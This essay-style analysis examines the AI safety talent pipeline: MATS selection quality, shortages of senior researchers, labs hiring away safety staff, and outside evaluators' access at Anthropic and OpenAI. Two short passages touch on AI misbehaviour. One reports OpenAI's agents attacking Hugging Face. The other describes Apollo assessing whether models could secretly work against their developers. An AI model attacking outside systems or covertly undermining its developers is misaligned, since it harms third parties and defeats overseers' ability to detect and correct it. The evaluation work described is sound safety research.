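Kidd pointed out that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The share of prospective mentors it accepted fell from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% in winter 2026. Habryka answered that he would expect the acceptance rate to fall if MATS were attracting more people who wanted the prestige and had learned how to impress selectors. The rate is weak evidence of the fellows' quality. If another 1,000 people apply and none of them is good enough, the rate falls even though MATS accepts the same fellows.

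Kidd also said that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a standard coding test had risen consistently. The published ratings don't show a steady rise. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, an unsigned 2026 analysis, gives average ratings of 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. Only the first three had taken place when Kidd made his claim. Ratings may have risen before 2024. Keeping them level while the programme grew is also an achievement.

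The ratings can't show whether Habryka was right either. Each one averages a fellow's marks for technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, so a higher mark for research could offset a lower one for knowledge of safety. Mentors also tend to give a fellow similar marks for all four.

The coding test is even less informative. Scores predicted who got in in three cohorts, but MATS found almost no relationship between fellows' scores and their mentors' later ratings. That may be partly because most people with low scores never became fellows.

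Habryka's more serious charge was that half of the fellows at the end of a programme couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, meaning one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. He accepted that they might be better machine-learning researchers than the early fellows, but thought they contributed less to the field. Kidd said the claim about half of the fellows didn't match his experience. He agreed that fellows probably spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than those of three years earlier, and thought this was good. MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but few fellows took part.

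Someone who attended both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 programmes guessed that quality had fallen slightly, because they met fewer people who greatly impressed them in 2025, but they also remembered more very incompetent people in 2023. They thought Habryka's charge was "somewhat true", since a few fellows in 2025 seemed never to have thought about existential risk. Most were very concerned about it, though, and a poll suggested that a significant minority had pre-ordered a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of human extinction from AI.

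Another commenter suggested an innocent explanation for the change. The early cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years and had been waiting for something like MATS. Once those people had been through the programme, the later, larger cohorts were bound to include more newcomers.

Intensive research can also narrow what people learn. One MATS participant said the programme had made them concentrate on a few areas and spend less time on the big picture, which may have reduced their understanding of the rest. Even so, MATS reported that fellows in summer 2023 rated their understanding of the main alignment agendas 1.75 points higher, on a 10-point scale, by the end of the research phase.

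Kidd and Habryka could both be largely right if fellows are becoming better at experiments and worse at explaining why the experiments matter. MATS could test this by asking graduating fellows to explain the main risks in writing, without internet access, and having someone mark the answers without knowing which cohort they came from. The person who attended twice suggested a similar test for applicants.

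They also disagreed about how much it matters. Habryka said he felt very pessimistic about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about existential risk, and that the employers who simply want good machine-learning researchers have the most money. Kidd replied that most of the technical mentors Habryka admires seem to care mainly about research ability and think people can learn strategy on the job. He also said Anthropic prefers people who share its mission, particularly for safety teams, but has trouble finding them. A fellow who can't explain the risks may therefore be at a disadvantage for a safety role, but probably not for a capabilities role.

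### Habryka's test for harmful programmes

Habryka favours programmes whose alumni are mainly rewarded for helping other people understand AI accurately. He expects a programme to do harm if it mostly moves people to where they are rewarded for building more powerful AI or for becoming more powerful themselves. He offered this only as the best short version of a more complicated judgement.

He reasons that safety researchers have mainly succeeded at producing evidence about how difficult alignment is. He thinks lab jobs have undermined that by pressuring huge numbers of people to understate the difficulty and the risks. The public warnings by Hubinger and Samuel Marks in September 2026 show that at least some senior lab researchers will speak plainly, but we can't infer from two people how many others stay quiet.

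A programme could make the test more concrete by recording who pays each of its alumni, whether they hold equity in an AI company, and who can stop them from publishing. A capabilities team clearly fails the test. A lab's safety team is harder to judge, since its members may document dangers while owning shares in the company that creates those dangers. A policy fellowship could also fail if its alumni mostly learn to win influence.

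The test is a poor guide to how useful the work is. Someone on a lab's safety team might fix a serious flaw despite having bad incentives, and someone at a non-profit might be honest and achieve nothing. The test works best for comparing jobs with similar work, such as evaluating models at a lab and at METR.

### Many juniors and few people to supervise them

Programmes are producing junior researchers faster than the field can supervise them. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate this year. It also found that some fellowships leave places unfilled. Żurek had worked in the field for only four months, based parts of her review on her own unpublished research, and relied heavily on material from Kidd and MATS.

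The 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025 suggest that many capable graduates still struggle to find work because there are too few people to supervise them. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations with money to hire often have no one to look after a new employee. They choose people who need little supervision, which makes it harder for juniors to gain the experience that would let them supervise others. A few larger organisations said they had the capacity to grow but were prevented by internal limits on headcount.

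AI is making the shortage of senior people worse. Interviewees said senior engineers get much more out of coding agents because they notice when the code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept it. Interviewees also expected that within two to five years they would need fewer people for junior technical work and more with good research judgement. MATS presented these findings as a summary of impressions, not a measurement. But programmes that train juniors have little reason to exaggerate a shortage of seniors, so the finding is fairly credible.

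According to Żurek, research managers are especially hard to find, even though they don't need to be great researchers. She also found shortages of senior operations staff and of people to run programmes. Only about 30 to 60 people worldwide work as grantmakers in AI safety.

The field may be causing part of the shortage itself. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and some posts stay open for months. An experienced professional from another field described going through eight selection stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Few people with a good job elsewhere will put up with such a long process, though employers may be right that many outsiders lack the necessary background.

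### Whether labs drain other organisations

When a lab hires a junior researcher, another graduate can usually fill the job that person would have taken elsewhere. Losing a senior researcher is much worse for a non-profit. If a non-profit has ten senior researchers who each supervise four juniors, and a lab hires two of them, eight juniors lose their supervisor. Another 50 fellowship graduates wouldn't replace that supervision. Lab researchers who mentor fellows provide some of it, but they don't create jobs for the fellows afterwards.

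Anthropic has attracted many experienced safety researchers, mostly from other labs. In an online discussion, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, named 30 people at Anthropic who had worked on technical safety before they joined. By her account, 21 had several years' experience on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine, including Hubinger and Marks, had worked full time on safety at universities or non-profits. She was working from memory, expected to be wrong about two or so, and thought there might be as many again whose histories were unclear.

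If Barnes's list is representative, about 30% of Anthropic's experienced safety hires came from outside the labs, which is still a significant loss for small organisations. By contrast, she thought METR had hired only two or three people who already had full-time jobs in technical safety. Another participant objected that at least 14 METR staff had long been involved in the field and would probably have done related work elsewhere. Barnes answered that most of them had never held a full-time technical safety job. She has a stake in the comparison, but even her critics agreed that METR had taken less talent than Anthropic.

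People also leave labs and take their experience with them. Barnes worked on alignment at OpenAI before she founded METR. One departure like hers can create many jobs outside the labs, so a simple count of arrivals and departures is misleading. Carlsmith moved in the other direction, from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, and the funder lost one of its senior thinkers.

Nobody seems to have counted these moves systematically, and Żurek found no reliable estimate of how many people work on AI safety in 2026. There is even less evidence about governments than about universities and non-profits. A proper study would record the previous and next employer of everyone who has held a senior safety job, including those who left the field.

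Published pay comparisons are scarce, and fellowship stipends are a poor guide to senior salaries. A lab can also try to buy a whole organisation. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI reportedly considered paying over $5 billion for the interpretability company Goodfire, which turned it down.

### Working on frontier models from outside

METR has studied labs' private models as an outsider, as Apollo has through its partnership with OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redactions hid anything important to its conclusions.

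Access can also be too brief to be very useful. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated on site. They had two days at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

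In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing what it had to remove. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

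These terms followed a dispute. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. The labs also worried that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors, and one proposal would stop anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That would make it harder for a small evaluator to compare companies or share its few senior staff between them.

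OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and saved versions of models. The terms vary a good deal.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
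| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

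Apollo negotiated some useful protections. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm.

In September Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and many safety researchers said these terms fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). When Apollo's team is contacted by someone OpenAI hasn't approved, it has to tell OpenAI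 before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

The rules may discourage employees who have something important to say. According to thezvi, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed this year had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said it dismissed them over information shared during an outside safety collaboration. All three said the new structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Thezvi still welcomed the agreements as a first step, but noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

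For most graduates, embedded work isn't yet a realistic alternative to a lab job. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have only six people each, far fewer than a single MATS cohort. The posts also require experience, and every other organisation wants experienced people too. A graduate could join METR or Apollo in a more junior role and learn from embedded colleagues.

### What programmes and funders can change

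Programmes have the most control over their choice of mentors. In 2024, a commenter argued that fellows' interests weren't fixed, because MATS selects both the mentors and the fellows. The commenter wanted many more mentors in governance. The mix of research areas at MATS has changed before. In winter 2023–24, 18% of fellows worked on evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and the share Kidd gave for evaluations alone in early 2026 was much higher.

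Dropping lab mentors would be a mistake, since good mentors are scarce. MATS could instead publish the share of fellows supervised by each lab's staff and add more advisers from outside the labs. It could also ask lab mentors to offer projects that fellows could continue elsewhere with open models. Funders could pay for the time that senior researchers at non-profits spend mentoring, so that labs aren't the only employers able to spare senior staff for it.

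More policy training would help only if it gives people the right experience. Employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know how government works, and recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Żurek counted roughly 15 to 20 governance fellowships, at least a few of which had accepted fewer people than they had room for. There may be too few suitable applicants, so a funder should ask why those places are empty before paying for more.

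Founder tracks have a similar problem. Kidd wants many more people to start organisations, but Żurek found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders. Another commenter on his post struggled to think of a successful safety organisation without at least one highly experienced founder. A founder track would probably do better to recruit people who have spent several years at a lab or non-profit than to persuade new graduates to start organisations. This might also draw some experienced people out of the labs.

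Kidd said on the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest improvement would be to train more "amplifiers", the people who manage and support research. Kairos and Constellation have started a residency for generalists, who often can't get into research fellowships. Funders could also pay for permanent research managers, which would train more juniors and create places for them.

Better support after graduation would make fellows less dependent on whichever lab already knows them. Employers suggested that mentors complete a standard evaluation covering each fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence. Some also wanted four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Żurek proposed that programmes pass good rejected applicants directly to the interview stage elsewhere. A few months of funding after a fellowship would give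 graduates time to wait for the right safety job.

MATS already tries to find out whether applicants care about the right problems by asking them to rank AI risks and scoring how closely their answers match a reference ranking. In summer 2026, mentors put 15.1% of the top-scoring fifth of applicants on their lists, compared with 3.8% of the lowest fifth, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*. Most of the difference arose because low scorers were less likely to reach the mentors. The variety of safety activities applicants had taken part in hardly mattered.

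The score measures agreement with MATS more than motive, and an applicant could learn the expected answer. MATS would learn more by asking applicants which jobs they would turn down and what would make them leave a lab. It could then compare the answers with the jobs those people hold two or three years later, to see whether any of the answers predict who goes into capabilities work.

An internal memo has urged MATS to filter more strictly for concern about AI safety. That would probably reduce the number of alumni who drift into capabilities work, but it could also reduce the programme's impact. Żurek noted that less committed fellows are more likely to leave the field, but that a programme makes more difference when it persuades one of them to stay.
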